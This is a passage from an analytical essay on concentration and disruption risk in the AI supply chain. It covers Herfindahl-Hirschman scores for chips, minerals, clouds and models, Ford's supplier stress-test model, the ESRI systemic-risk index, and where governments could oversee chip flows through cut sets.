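| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 | Only one maker |
| Gallium, a metal used in some chips | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 | Official statistics |

American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Models and clouds, which get most of the attention in debates about AI competition, score below that line, and everything else in the table scores far above it. Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises towards the raw inputs, which is broadly right, but the rise is uneven. Chip-design software scores 2,030, half of memory's score, and copper mining scores 1,206, about the same as model usage.

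The data vary in quality, and Akimitsu sorts them into four confidence tiers. "Measured" figures come from official statistics or direct counts, "derived" figures from calculations on measured ones, "modeled" figures from documented estimates, and "proxy" figures from a stand-in for the quantity of interest. The gallium score is derived because it is calculated from China's share of gallium production, which the US Geological Survey measures. The cloud score is a proxy because it uses revenue data from Synergy Research Group in place of computing capacity. The model score is also a proxy because it uses traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that passes developers' requests to many companies' models.

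The paper lists no tier for the three chip steps. It describes several chip figures as analysts' estimates, which fits the figures for memory (from Counterpoint Research) and packaging (from TrendForce). The lithography score follows from ASML being the only maker. Akimitsu leaves the smallest suppliers' squared shares out of the sum, so most of the scores are slightly too low. For example, the packaging score of 8,100 is just TSMC's 90% share squared. If one other firm did all the remaining packaging, the score would be 8,200.

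### Firms or countries

For gallium, the table counts countries instead of firms. A score of 9,804 means that one government can refuse nearly all exports, as China did to the United States in 2024, but not that one factory makes nearly all the gallium. Counting countries is useful for assessing the risk of export refusals, but assessing the risk of fires requires counting firms or, better still, factories.

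Memory supply is more concentrated by country than by firm. SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises from 4,174 for firms to 6,682 for countries. South Korea has a 79% share and the United States has 21%.

The difference between scores by firm and by country is largest for models. Many firms develop them, and if each firm's share is based on the number of frontier models it released, the score for 2025 is about 490. Akimitsu's score by the developer's country rises from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese. The 2026 figure covers only 23 models. A split of 16, 6 and 1 between three countries would produce this score, and it would drop to 4,934 if two of the sixteen had come from the second country instead. The 2025 figures are more reliable because they cover 164 models, of which 48% were Chinese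 and 41% American, and those two shares alone give a score of about 4,040. Usage is also concentrated by country. Chinese models had about 66% of OpenRouter's traffic in July 2026 and American ones 33%, which gives a score of about 5,400.

However, a high country score gives a government less power over models than over gallium. The Chinese models in those usage figures are open-weight, so the Chinese government cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

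### Where the market ends

All these scores depend on which products the analyst puts in the same market. ASML has 100% of EUV lithography, but Dutch firms had 79% of the market for all lithography tools in 2024 and Japanese firms had 17%, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The score for this wider market is about 6,500. High-bandwidth memory scored about 3,900 in the second quarter of 2026, but the score for all DRAM, the type of chip stacked to make it, is about 2,750 based on Counterpoint Research's market shares.

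Akimitsu replies that the market should end where substitution becomes hard. This works well for EUV, since including older lithography machines would hide the dependence on ASML. It works less well for packaging, where the market is defined as CoWoS, TSMC's own method, so TSMC is bound to have a very high share. It is more useful to ask whether an accelerator designer could switch to another company's method, and how soon.

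The model layer's score depends the most on where the market boundary is drawn. OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably spread their requests among more companies than most users do. Among consumers, ChatGPT had 60% of visits to chatbots in 2024, according to Conversable Economist's *The AI Market Ecosystem* (2025). That share alone gives a score of 3,600, three times the OpenRouter figure and not far below the score for memory. The two figures come from different years, but that gap is too large to ignore. The claim that the model layer is unconcentrated is more accurate for developers who can switch than for the general public.

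Which suppliers to count also depends on the time frame. Ordinary memory chips cannot replace stacked memory this month, but their makers might learn to produce it over several years, which makes them relevant to a longer-term count.

### Why the map gives much lower scores

Cen and colleagues also calculated HHIs for their map of the AI supply chain. Theirs are far lower, at 540 for computing and hardware, 360 for models and 200 overall on the 10,000-point scale, mainly because they use each organisation's share of reported relationships rather than its share of sales.

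Even a monopoly would get a modest score this way. If a company is the only supplier to 100 customers, with one recorded relationship for each, both ends of every relationship have to count for the shares to add up to 100%. The monopolist therefore has 50% of the total and each customer has 0.5%. The HHI is 2,525, although every customer depends on the same supplier. The computing category also combines many steps, so a packaging monopoly would be only a small part of it. Cen and colleagues expect that revenue shares would give higher scores.

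Their score for models is the score that about 28 equal organisations would produce. They take this as a sign of concentration, because the category contains 1,204 companies, and of good coverage, because 28 is below the number of seeds (36). But a search built around 36 seeds would push the result towards a few dozen organisations even if the industry were less concentrated.

They also report that concentration has been rising, citing the growing share of relationships held by the best-connected 10% and a rising Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. However, the equivalent number of equal organisations also trended upwards, so the HHI fell. These trends are compatible if many small companies joined the map while the leaders became more evenly matched. More evenly matched leaders would help a buyer looking for alternatives, but the additional small companies would make little difference.

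### Cheap inputs and expensive ones

Competition authorities worry about concentration mainly because a dominant supplier can raise its prices. Akimitsu argues that this is the wrong worry for the minerals in AI hardware. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, then for small changes

percentage change in the product's cost = θ × percentage change in the input's price

If a metal accounts for 0.1% of the cost of making a chip, tripling the metal's price raises that cost by only 0.2%. But if the factory cannot get the metal at all, it cannot make the chip. The danger is therefore losing the supply, and the metal's price indicates little about how much damage that would do.

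In a partial shortage, a chipmaker that can afford to pay ten times the usual price for the metal can outbid most other users. It can also buy a large stock in advance. A shortage would therefore stop production only if it were nearly total or lasted longer than the stock.

The argument does not apply to every concentrated step. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of what the main designers spent on accelerator components in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 15% for packaging and 13% for logic dies. A 10% rise in the price of memory would raise component costs by about 6%, so memory buyers have to worry about price as well as availability.

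Prices also don't follow concentration closely. ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* reports that high-bandwidth memory prices were lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while ordinary memory prices surged. High-bandwidth memory was more concentrated by HHI. Its price fell mainly because the existing generation had become cheaper and the next one was late. The article forecasts a sharp rise in 2027.

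### Lesser-known steps

If a cheap input can stop production, the list of steps has to include it. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer*, which uses CSET's research, breaks chipmaking down into individual tools and materials. Lin used it in *Beyond TSMC and EUV* to look for chokepoints that seldom make the news. The figures below come from the Explorer's older data, from around 2021.

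| Input | Use | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Resist-processing tools | Coating wafers with light-sensitive material | Screen and Tokyo Electron, Japan (96%) |
| Wafer bonding and aligning tools | Joining wafers | EV Group, Austria (83%) |
| Rapid thermal processing tools | Heating wafers briefly at several stages | Applied Materials, Mattson and Veeco (90%) |
| Advanced photomasks | Carrying the pattern that the lithography machine prints | Firms in Japan (53%), the United States (40%) and Taiwan (7%) |
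| Wafer handlers | Moving wafers between tools | Japanese firms (88%) |

An EUV machine is useless without wafers coated in resist, so the makers of resist-processing tools are arguably as necessary as ASML. Two firms make nearly all of these tools, which gives a buyer some protection against an accident at one of them. But both firms are Japanese, so a single government could restrict nearly all of the supply.

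A high score can be a false alarm, as it is for wafer handlers. Japan's 88% share gives them a country score of at least 7,744, well above memory's. But Lin points out that the machines are relatively simple and five other countries already make them, so other suppliers could probably expand. Production of the furnaces that grow silicon crystals is also highly concentrated, but the furnaces are comparatively easy to copy. Lin considers rapid thermal processing tools a more significant chokepoint because several stages of chipmaking require them.

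The Explorer marks an input as most concentrated if firms from one country have more than 75% of the market. It assigns a firm to the country where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, wherever the factories are. Ownership can change a country's share considerably. Lin counts Mattson among the American suppliers of thermal tools, but CSET notes that Beijing E-Town, a Chinese company, bought it in 2016, so the 90% overstates American control over that step.

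The Emerging Technology Observatory has since updated most of its data to 2024 and added shares for individual companies, as it explains in *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors*. Old figures can mislead because market shares sometimes change quickly, even in specialised equipment. China's share of the tools that polish wafers flat rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023. CSET warns that market share lags behind technical progress, so a new competitor may have a working product well before it affects the HHI.

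### One score for the whole industry

A list of HHIs does not show how vulnerable the industry is as a whole. Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio (2025), in *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry*, combine computing, energy, capital, talent and data into a single index. Each input has a vulnerability V between 0 and 1 and a weight α, and the weights add up to 1:

index = 1 − (1 − V₁)^α₁ × (1 − V₂)^α₂ × … × (1 − V₅)^α₅

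The index multiplies the terms because the inputs are complements. If one input is completely unavailable, its V is 1, so its term is zero and the index reaches its maximum of 1, however secure the other inputs are. The idea comes from the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

| Input | Vulnerability | Weight | Term in the formula |
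|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 0.854 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Energy | 0.900 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Capital | 0.525 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| Talent | 0.537 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Data | 0.293 | 0.05 | 0.98 |

Pirrone and colleagues report an index of 0.82, which they call extreme vulnerability, although the rounded figures in the table give 0.81. They say energy is becoming the tightest constraint. With equal weights throughout, they report an index of only 0.55, but their published components give 0.59. A language model suggested the original weights under the supervision of the researchers, who call them preliminary.

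Energy's first place depends on those weights. With equal weights, its vulnerability falls to 0.67, below computing's 0.83. Even with the original weights, computing reduces the product slightly more than energy does, because computing's weight is larger.

The energy score has a more basic problem. Half of it divides the growth of AI's energy use (15% a year) by the growth of global energy production (4% a year). The ratio is 3.75, and the method counts any ratio above 1 as 1, the maximum vulnerability. But an industry can grow faster than the energy supply without running short. If an industry uses 1% of the world's energy and its use grows by 15%, it needs an extra 0.15% of world production, and a 4% increase in production is more than 25 times that. Another 40% of the score compares AI's carbon emissions with the world's in the same way, which measures a possible reason for regulation,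 not a shortage of power.

The remaining 10% measures whether improvements in energy efficiency are slowing. Pirrone and colleagues set it at zero, with low confidence. When they leave out this figure and one other uncertain estimate, energy's vulnerability rises to 1 and so does the whole index. They say this strengthens their findings, but it seems to me more like a reason to doubt the formula. An index of 1 means the industry cannot produce anything, yet the same data show its energy use growing by 15% a year.

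Electricity may still be a serious constraint, and Akimitsu gives more direct evidence of this. A typical new American power plant waits about five years to connect to the grid, up from less than two in 2008. The HHI would not show this delay because it comes from approvals and construction rather than a dominant supplier.

### Capacity, time and reliability

The HHI also doesn't measure spare capacity. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic dies, which gives a score of at least 8,100, the same as for packaging. In 2025, the four largest accelerator designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production, but more than 90% of its CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Packaging and memory were limiting accelerator production, whereas the designers could get more logic dies by outbidding other customers. TSMC's failure would be a disaster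 for either logic or packaging, but the HHI could not have shown which would run short first.

The memory market became less concentrated during the shortage. As Samsung gained ground on SK Hynix, the HHI fell from about 4,760 in the second quarter of 2025 to about 3,900 a year later. But memory was still sold out, and Epoch AI expected the bottleneck to continue through 2027.

Suppliers at steps with almost the same score can take very different amounts of time to replace. Gallium has an HHI of 9,804 and EUV lithography 10,000, but only gallium has unused alternative sources. Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium, and Western plants that already refine alumina could add equipment to recover it. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing alumina and zinc processing could yield five times current gallium production. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan used to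 produce gallium but stopped when cheaper Chinese gallium became available.

Akimitsu finds that the processing of other minerals is also much more concentrated than their deposits. China has 32% of graphite reserves but processes 93% of the world's graphite, and it refines 79% of the world's cobalt with barely 1% of the reserves. New refineries could therefore reduce the concentration, though they would take years to build and would have to compete with established Chinese producers.

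Even when another supplier exists, switching to it can take too long. According to Dataquest India's *Who really controls chip supply?*, chip factories typically need 6 to 18 months to approve a replacement equipment supplier. Suppose two suppliers split the market for a critical part equally, and a factory buys from one of them, holds three months of stock and needs a year to approve the other. The market's HHI is 5,000, half that of a monopoly, but if the factory's supplier fails, the factory still stops for nine months.

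A sole supplier may also be very reliable, perhaps because it won the market by being better than its rivals. For example, a sole supplier might fail in 1% of years, while three suppliers of equal size would each fail in 10%. The sole supplier scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and the three score 3,333. But if a failure lasts the whole year and nobody has spare capacity, the sole supplier loses an average of 1% of output a year and the three lose 10%. If their failures are independent, though, all three fail together in only 0.1% of years, so a buyer who could survive losing a third of its supply, but not all of it, should still prefer the three.

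## Estimating what is lost when one supplier stops

An analyst can estimate how much production would be lost if ASML or TSMC stopped, even though nobody knows how likely that is in a given year. The analyst builds a model of the supply chain, removes one supplier, and calculates how much less everyone else can produce. Repeating this for each supplier shows which stoppages would reduce production most.

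Such a model can combine the pattern of links, which centrality scores use, with the availability of substitutes, which the HHI approximates. It also measures losses in units such as cars or computing time, so an analyst can compare losing a foundry with losing a cloud provider. But it needs far more data than either measure, and the analyst has to guess where data are missing.

### Removing nodes from the toy network

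Calculating losses requires adding quantities to the toy network. Suppose Cloud 1 buys all its chips from Designer 1, and Cloud 2 buys half from each designer. Lab A rents half its compute from each cloud, and Lab B rents only from Cloud 2. The labs are the same size, nobody has stockpiles or can switch suppliers, and a buyer that loses half its supply loses half its output.

If Designer 1 stops, Cloud 1 gets no chips and Cloud 2 gets half its usual number. Lab A then receives nothing from Cloud 1 and half the usual amount from Cloud 2, so it loses 75% of its computing. Lab B loses 50%. Together the labs lose 62.5%.

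| Node that stops | Lab A's loss | Lab B's loss | Total loss | Total loss if Lab A needs both clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Foundry | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cloud 2 | 50% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Designer 1 | 75% | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| Designer 2 | 25% | 50% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Cloud 1 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 50% |

Lithography, whose betweenness was zero, now ties for first place with Foundry, and Cloud 2 drops below both.

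In the "total loss" column, the losses for the two clouds add up to 100%, as do those for the two designers, because each node's loss equals its share of the supply at its step. When nobody can switch and output falls in proportion to supply, the model only reproduces the market shares.

In the last column, Lab A's two clouds are complements, so it can't operate without both. Cloud 1 still provides only 25% of the computing, but losing it reduces output by 50%. This kind of model is most useful where inputs are complements, because losing a small supplier can then cause a large drop in output.

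### How Ford tested its suppliers

In 2011, floods in Thailand disrupted a company that supplied one of Ford's suppliers, and Ford had to stop making one of its most profitable product lines worldwide. Ford had about 1,400 direct suppliers with 4,400 sites, and up to ten tiers of suppliers between its own plants and its raw materials. Its managers estimated that a traditional risk analysis of the direct suppliers alone would take two or three years, by which time it would be out of date. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes the model that Ford used instead.

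The model does not depend on the cause of a stoppage. A fire and a strike that each close a factory for six weeks usually reduce Ford's output by the same number of cars, and Ford's possible responses are much the same. Ford could therefore start with the time each site would need to recover, without estimating the probability of each event.

The model stops one node for its time to recover and searches for the response that loses the least. Ford can use up stocks, order from other suppliers and choose which plants to idle. The computer records the loss, restores the node and moves on to the next. In the simplest version, it chooses how much each plant makes, and how many sales to lose, so as to

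minimise Σ fⱼ × lⱼ

while satisfying two conditions:

production of vehicle j + lⱼ ≥ dⱼ × t − sⱼ

total production at plant i ≤ cᵢ × t

Here lⱼ is the number of lost sales of vehicle j, fⱼ the profit on each, dⱼ the weekly demand, sⱼ the stock, cᵢ the plant's weekly capacity and t the time to recover in weeks. The first condition requires Ford to meet demand from stock or production, or count it as lost. The second prevents plants from exceeding their capacity. A fuller version follows parts through several tiers. It limits the output of each product by its scarcest part, as in the accelerator formula earlier, and treats the same part from different suppliers as interchangeable.

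In an invented example, a carmaker sells 60 trucks a week at a profit of $5,000 each and 40 small cars a week at $1,000 each. Every vehicle needs one sensor. The sensor's main supplier stops for ten weeks, the carmaker has 200 sensors in stock, and another supplier can make 60 a week. The carmaker needs 1,000 sensors over the ten weeks but has only 800 available, so it loses 200 sales. Cutting both vehicles by the same percentage would lose $680,000 in profit. In the model, the carmaker cuts only small cars and loses $200,000.

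The time to survive is the largest t that satisfies the model's conditions with no lost sales. In the example, the carmaker is short of 40 sensors a week and has 200 in stock, so its time to survive is five weeks.

Suppliers tend to be optimistic about how fast they would recover, and the time to survive shows how much that optimism matters. If Ford can survive for 20 weeks without a site and the supplier promises to recover in three, recovery could take six times as long as promised without Ford losing any production. If Ford can survive for only three days, it has to question the supplier closely. For many of the suppliers, Ford's time to survive was less than a week.

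Ford examined 4,534 sites. Losing any one of 2,773 of them would have had no effect on vehicle production, while losing any one of 408 would have had a very high impact. (The paper gives 2,600 as the number of sites with some effect, but subtracting 2,773 from 4,534 leaves 1,761.) Ford had been monitoring more than 400 sites whose loss would have had almost no effect. A two-week stoppage at one of the high-impact sites it had overlooked would have cost between several hundred thousand dollars and $2.5 billion in revenue, depending on the site.

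The amount Ford spent at a site did not predict how much profit it would lose if the site shut down. Some of the largest potential losses came from cheap, standardised parts, including a sensor that Ford's purchasing staff had given little attention. This supports the earlier argument about cheap minerals and photoresist, since a list of Ford's most expensive purchases would not have included the sensor.

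Cheap parts can also be harder to protect. Ford can ask a major supplier to open a second factory, but it has less influence over a supplier from which it buys little. Competition may have left only a few makers of a low-margin part. Simchi-Levi and colleagues suggest redesigning products to share a standard part, so that Ford buys more from the supplier and gains bargaining power.

These losses are predictions, and the researchers disguised Ford's data before publication, so the pattern is more informative than the exact amounts. The model also finds the best possible response and assumes that rerouting parts costs little and takes little time, so a real purchasing department would probably do worse.

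### Adding time to the toy network

A simple way to include time in the toy network is to multiply the share of output lost by the length of the shortage:

loss = share of output lost × (time to recover − time to survive)

If customers can survive without a supplier for longer than its repair takes, the loss is zero. If Lithography takes 36 months to recover and the rest of the chain can survive for 12 months without it, the loss is 100% of output for 24 months. If Cloud 2 fails for 12 hours and its customers can't survive without it, the loss is 75% of output for half a day, or 0.375 of a day's output. It would take almost 2,000 such outages to equal the loss from Lithography.

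Outages are much more frequent, though. If Cloud 2 failed for 12 hours every month, the yearly loss would be 4.5 days of output. The average yearly loss from Lithography would be larger only if its chance of stopping were above about 0.6% a year. Ford's approach postpones estimating probabilities, which saves a lot of work, but anyone deciding how much to spend on protection eventually has to estimate them.

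Losing 24 months of output would also cause a long partial shortage rather than a two-year shutdown of the labs. Suppose every accelerator lasts five years, the total number is normally constant, and deliveries stop for 24 months. The number of working accelerators falls gradually as old ones wear out, until 40% are missing. The shortage stays at 40% for three years, because the missing accelerators would still have been in use, and then shrinks to zero over another two. The loss adds up to 24 months of normal output, spread over seven years. A lab could keep its existing services running during such a shortage by training fewer new models, but it might not have that option during a cloud outage.

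### From one company to a whole economy

Ford's model measures only the harm to Ford, but a government would want to know the harm to everyone. Diem, Borsos and colleagues propose the Economic Systemic Risk Index (ESRI) to measure this wider harm in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (2021). A firm's ESRI is the share of the whole network's output that would be lost if the firm failed and nobody replaced its output or its orders. They calculated it for 91,595 Hungarian firms, using value-added tax (VAT) records that show how much each firm sold to each of the others.

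The calculation divides a firm's inputs into essential and non-essential ones. A tyre maker can't work without rubber, but it can manage for a while without consultants. The share of its normal output that a firm can still produce is

output = min(E, β + N)

E is the available share of the firm's scarcest essential input. β is the share of output the firm could produce without any non-essential inputs, and N is the share that the available non-essential inputs add. When every input is available, E and β + N both equal 1. If rubber is essential and half of it is missing, E is 0.5 and output can't exceed 50%, however much of everything else the firm has.

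The journal version, Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2022), illustrates the difference with a firm that has two essential suppliers and one non-essential supplier. Losing either essential supplier stops the firm's production completely, while losing the non-essential one reduces it by a third.

The calculation of a firm's ESRI sets that firm's sales and purchases to zero, then recalculates every other firm's output in rounds. Shortages spread downstream to customers, and lost orders spread upstream to suppliers. In the toy network, Lab B rents two-thirds of Cloud 2's capacity, so if Lab B closed, Cloud 2 would lose two-thirds of its sales. The calculation ends when no firm's output changes by more than one percentage point in a round. Each firm's final output is the lower of the amount it has the inputs to produce and the amount it can sell.

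Customers can partly replace a failed supplier. The records don't show which firms have spare capacity, so Diem and colleagues estimate this from market shares:

share of deliveries that nobody replaces = failed firm's normal sales / current sales of the rest of its industry

with a maximum of 1. If a firm with 10% of the market fails, the others have 90%, so about 11% of its deliveries are lost and competitors make up the rest. A firm with half the market or more is irreplaceable, because its competitors would have to at least double their output. The lost share also rises if the competitors are themselves short of inputs.

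Finally, the index adds up every firm's loss, weighted by its sales:

ESRI = Σ (firm i's sales / all firms' sales) × (1 − hᵢ)

where hᵢ is the share of its normal output that firm i still produces at the end.

### The 32 riskiest firms

The failure of most firms would barely affect the Hungarian economy. Only 165 firms had an ESRI above 1%. Of these, 32 had an ESRI of about 23%, which means that if any one of them failed, nearly a quarter of the economy's output would be affected. These 32 were 0.035% of all firms and accounted for 45% of the total risk.

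The scores are so similar because the firms depend on one another. About two-thirds of them form a core in which the failure of one brings down the others, so it makes little difference which fails first. Most of the remaining third are small firms that score high because they supply the core, and would score low if they sold the same goods to less important customers. Diem and colleagues point out that several of these small firms would become much less risky if their customers in the core found a second supplier.

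For most firms, size predicts ESRI well, explaining about 90% of the variation when both are on logarithmic scales. But it doesn't predict ESRI well among the highest-scoring firms, where some are thousands of times larger than others with the same score. A government that watched only the largest companies would therefore miss several of the most critical ones.

The 23% depends heavily on which inputs count as essential. In Diem and colleagues' main scenario, physical goods are essential to manufacturers and all other inputs are non-essential. The top group grows to 66 firms, with scores of about 42%, if every input is essential to every firm, and disappears if none is. Membership also changes quickly. Only 20 of the 32 top firms in 2016 were still in the group a year later.

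### When two suppliers fail together

Removing one firm at a time misses firms that back each other up. Suppose that in the toy network either cloud could take over all of Lab A's work. Losing Cloud 1 would then stop no work, and losing Cloud 2 would stop only Lab B, a loss of 50%. Losing both would stop all work, a loss of 100%, or twice the sum of the separate losses.

Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026), in *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, looked for such pairs in tax records for 86,385 firms in Ecuador. In the seafood industry's network, they found two cargo handlers with market shares of 33% and 5%. The network would lose 6.5% of its output if only the first failed, 0.2% if only the second failed, and 35% if both failed. For the most extreme pair in the national network, the separate losses would add up to 0.36%, but the loss if both failed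 would be 94%, or 257 times as much.

The extreme pair consists of a small firm that supplies something essential to one of the economy's critical firms, and a large competitor that can take over those deliveries if only the small firm fails. If both fail, the critical firm stops, and much of the economy stops as a result.

In a random sample of two million pairs of firms, only 0.14% had a joint loss more than four times the sum of their separate losses. But earthquakes, wars and export restrictions don't affect firms at random. For example, SK Hynix and Samsung are obvious backups for each other, and one South Korean government decision could affect both.

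The estimated losses for Ecuador are hard to believe. By the same calculation, the failure of any one of 64 Ecuadorian firms would eliminate more than 80% of national output. Companies close all the time, but no country is known to have lost four-fifths of its economy as a result of a single closure. Fialkowski and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may be upper bounds, because the largest cascades might take months and firms could find new suppliers in that time. The model also leaves out prices, so it ignores the possibility that a critical firm could outbid others for scarce inputs. Its finding that backups can fail together is more credible than its loss estimates.

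### Changing who supplies whom

If the risk comes partly from the pattern of links, changing the pattern might reduce it without extra factories or stocks. *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* (Zelbi, Ialongo and Thurner, 2025) tested this on six networks of about 1,000 firms each from Ecuador and Hungary. Two of the six are copies of others without the transaction values. A program picks two customers in the same industry that buy the same type of product and swaps their suppliers, so each firm still buys the same mix of inputs. It then recalculates the average ESRI and keeps the swap if the average falls. It also keeps some swaps that raise the average, because they can make better swaps possible later.

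After tens of thousands of swaps, the average ESRI fell by between 16% (food production in Hungary) and 50% (soft drinks in Ecuador). When the program accepted every swap regardless of risk, the average stayed within about 10% of its original level. The real networks were therefore roughly as risky as randomly arranged ones. This makes sense, since firms can't see how their choice of supplier affects the rest of the economy.

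The program treats firms in the same industry as interchangeable and ignores the cost of switching. A buyer may have chosen its supplier for quality or price, in which case the safer network would be more expensive. However, Zelbi and colleagues cite evidence that about 55% of supply links disappear within a year, so a small incentive might steer some firms that are already changing suppliers towards safer arrangements.

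Rewiring can help less with AI hardware, because a swap requires a second supplier. No rearrangement of the toy network reduces the loss from Foundry. If Cloud 1 also bought half its chips from each designer, the loss from Designer 1 would fall from 62.5% to 50%, but the loss from Designer 2 would rise from 37.5% to 50%.

### Why there are no such scores for AI

Nobody appears to have published ESRI scores for the global AI supply chain, but computing time is no longer an obstacle. The software in *ESRIcascade.jl* (Devetak and Klimek, 2026) scores every firm in an artificial economy of 100,000 firms in 7 minutes, while the older code took 16 hours. At that speed, an analyst could rerun the calculation about 200 times a day with different guesses about which inputs are essential, and see which firms still rank highest.

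The software can also weight firms by measures other than sales, such as number of workers. For AI, an analyst might count accelerators or users. The choice can matter a great deal because a ministry may care more about hospitals losing access to a model than about lost revenue. In *Propagation of disruptions in supply networks of essential goods*, Schueller, Diem and colleagues (2022) similarly measured pork shortages for Austria's population instead of lost sales, and identified around 30 critical sites out of 22,938.

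The main obstacle is a lack of data. The United States is the only OECD country without a value-added tax (VAT), so NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google have no US VAT records like those used in the Hungarian and Ecuadorian studies. National tax records would also show only part of a supply chain that crosses borders. Diem and colleagues leave out foreign suppliers and customers, which is a serious omission for Hungary and would be far worse for an accelerator made from Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean technology. Companies can't easily fill the gap either. *Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk* cites a global survey in which most companies understood the risks only as far as their direct suppliers.

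Researchers have built partial substitutes. *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* (Köse, Diem and colleagues, 2026) maps more than 1,300 firms using relationships that a language model extracted from chip companies' archived websites. The links have no quantities, so the map can't show whether a customer buys 1% or 100% of its chips from a supplier. Only 22% of its supply links also appear in a commercial database used for comparison, which suggests that each source misses many links.

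*Inequality in economic shock exposures across the global firm-level supply network* (Chakraborty, Reisch and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a worldwide version. It removes firms from a global network and measures the losses in each country, but it estimates a firm's size from its number of links, and its main results assume customers can't replace a failed supplier. *From Topology to Trajectory* (2026) simulates export bans and sanctions in a chip network that includes ASML and TSMC, but the network has only six nodes and seven links, fewer than the toy network here.

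Even with complete sales records, ESRI's rule for replacing suppliers would work badly for AI hardware. Samsung had a 22% share of the high-bandwidth memory market at the end of 2025, and the rule implies that competitors would replace 72% of Samsung's deliveries if it stopped. But all three makers were sold out by May 2026, so customers could have replaced almost none of those deliveries quickly.

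The Hungarian industry categories create the opposite problem for TSMC because they put all makers of electronic components in one group. TSMC would look partly replaceable by memory makers, even though they can't produce its logic dies. The group is varied. In Diem and colleagues' data, two randomly chosen component makers had no category of input in common 56% of the time.

The rule for essential inputs would also need changing. In the main Hungarian scenario, service companies have no essential inputs, and clouds and AI labs would count as service companies. Under that rule, a cloud that lost its only source of accelerators would lose output only in proportion to what it spends on them. Devetak and Klimek's software would help because it lets the analyst classify each pair of industries separately, but someone would still have to decide how long a cloud can operate without new accelerators.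 ESRI can't include the answer because its rounds of calculation don't correspond to days or months, so it would treat a 12-hour cloud outage and a three-year lithography stoppage the same way.

Ford's approach is more promising for the hardware steps, because comparing survival and recovery times can give a useful answer even when one of them is very uncertain. The existing 16-week supply of dies would run out long before a replacement foundry was ready, whether it took two years or five to build, so the foundry is a single point of failure for new accelerators.

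## Where oversight reaches furthest: chips, clouds or models

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes two kinds of power that a state can gain from a network others depend on. Networks tend to form hubs, nodes with far more links than the rest, because it is cheapest to connect where everyone else already has. A state with legal authority over a hub can demand information about what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard can watch every prisoner. The state can also stop others from using the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

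Governments have used SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries banks' messages about international transfers, both to gather information and to cut off access. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury made it hand over data on transfers so that investigators could trace terrorist funding. In 2012, it disconnected sanctioned Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

A state may be able to collect information through a network without being able to cut others off from it, or the reverse. Farrell and Newman find that the United States could make internet companies provide information about foreigners, but had no institutions for ordering them to cut off whole countries. European governments have trouble getting information, because their own privacy laws limit the data that internet companies may keep. A supplier's position in the AI supply chain therefore only partly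 determines what a government can do through it. The Dutch government has authority over ASML, and the American government over NVIDIA, the largest clouds and most of the leading labs outside China, but each can do only what its laws allow.

### Cut sets

A cut set is a group of nodes that every path from one end of a network to the other must cross. It is minimal if leaving out any member would open a path. Between Lithography and the labs, the toy network has four minimal cut sets:

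- Foundry
- Designer 1 and Designer 2
- Designer 1 and Cloud 2
- Cloud 1 and Cloud 2

Designer 1 and Cloud 2 belong to different stages, but they work as a pair because Designer 1 is Cloud 1's only supplier and all of Designer 2's sales go to Cloud 2.

By Menger's theorem, the size of the smallest cut set equals the largest number of paths that share no intermediate node. All paths from Lithography go through Foundry, so the smallest cut set has one node. Below Foundry, one path runs through Designer 1 and Cloud 1 to Lab A, and a separate path runs through Designer 2 and Cloud 2 to Lab B. Cutting off both labs below Foundry therefore requires removing at least two nodes.

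Cut sets also show where an overseer could collect complete sales records, but those records can still reveal little about the labs. Suppose Foundry makes 200 chips and all quantities keep the same proportions as before. Designer 1 receives 125 chips and Designer 2 receives 75. Cloud 1 buys 50 and Cloud 2 buys 150, and each lab rents the equivalent of 100. An overseer wants to know how many chips Lab B is using. It knows the map and Foundry's total output, and it can read the sales records of one cut set.

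| Whose records the overseer reads | Number of nodes | Possible answers for Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 1 | 0 to 200 chips |
| Designer 1 and Designer 2 | 2 | 0 to 150 chips |
| Designer 1 and Cloud 2 | 2 | 100 chips |
| Cloud 1 and Cloud 2 | 2 | 100 chips |

Going by Foundry's records alone, Lab B could have every chip or none. The designers' records narrow the range a little, because they show 50 chips going to Cloud 1, which serves only Lab A. Cloud 2's records establish how many chips Lab B has. Foundry is the smallest cut set and so the most convenient place to stop production, but its records are the least useful for finding out who has the chips.

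Records from Designer 1 and Cloud 2 lead to the same answer as records from the two clouds only if the map is right. If Cloud 1 had a customer that the overseer didn't know about, that customer would appear in Cloud 1's records but not in Designer 1's.

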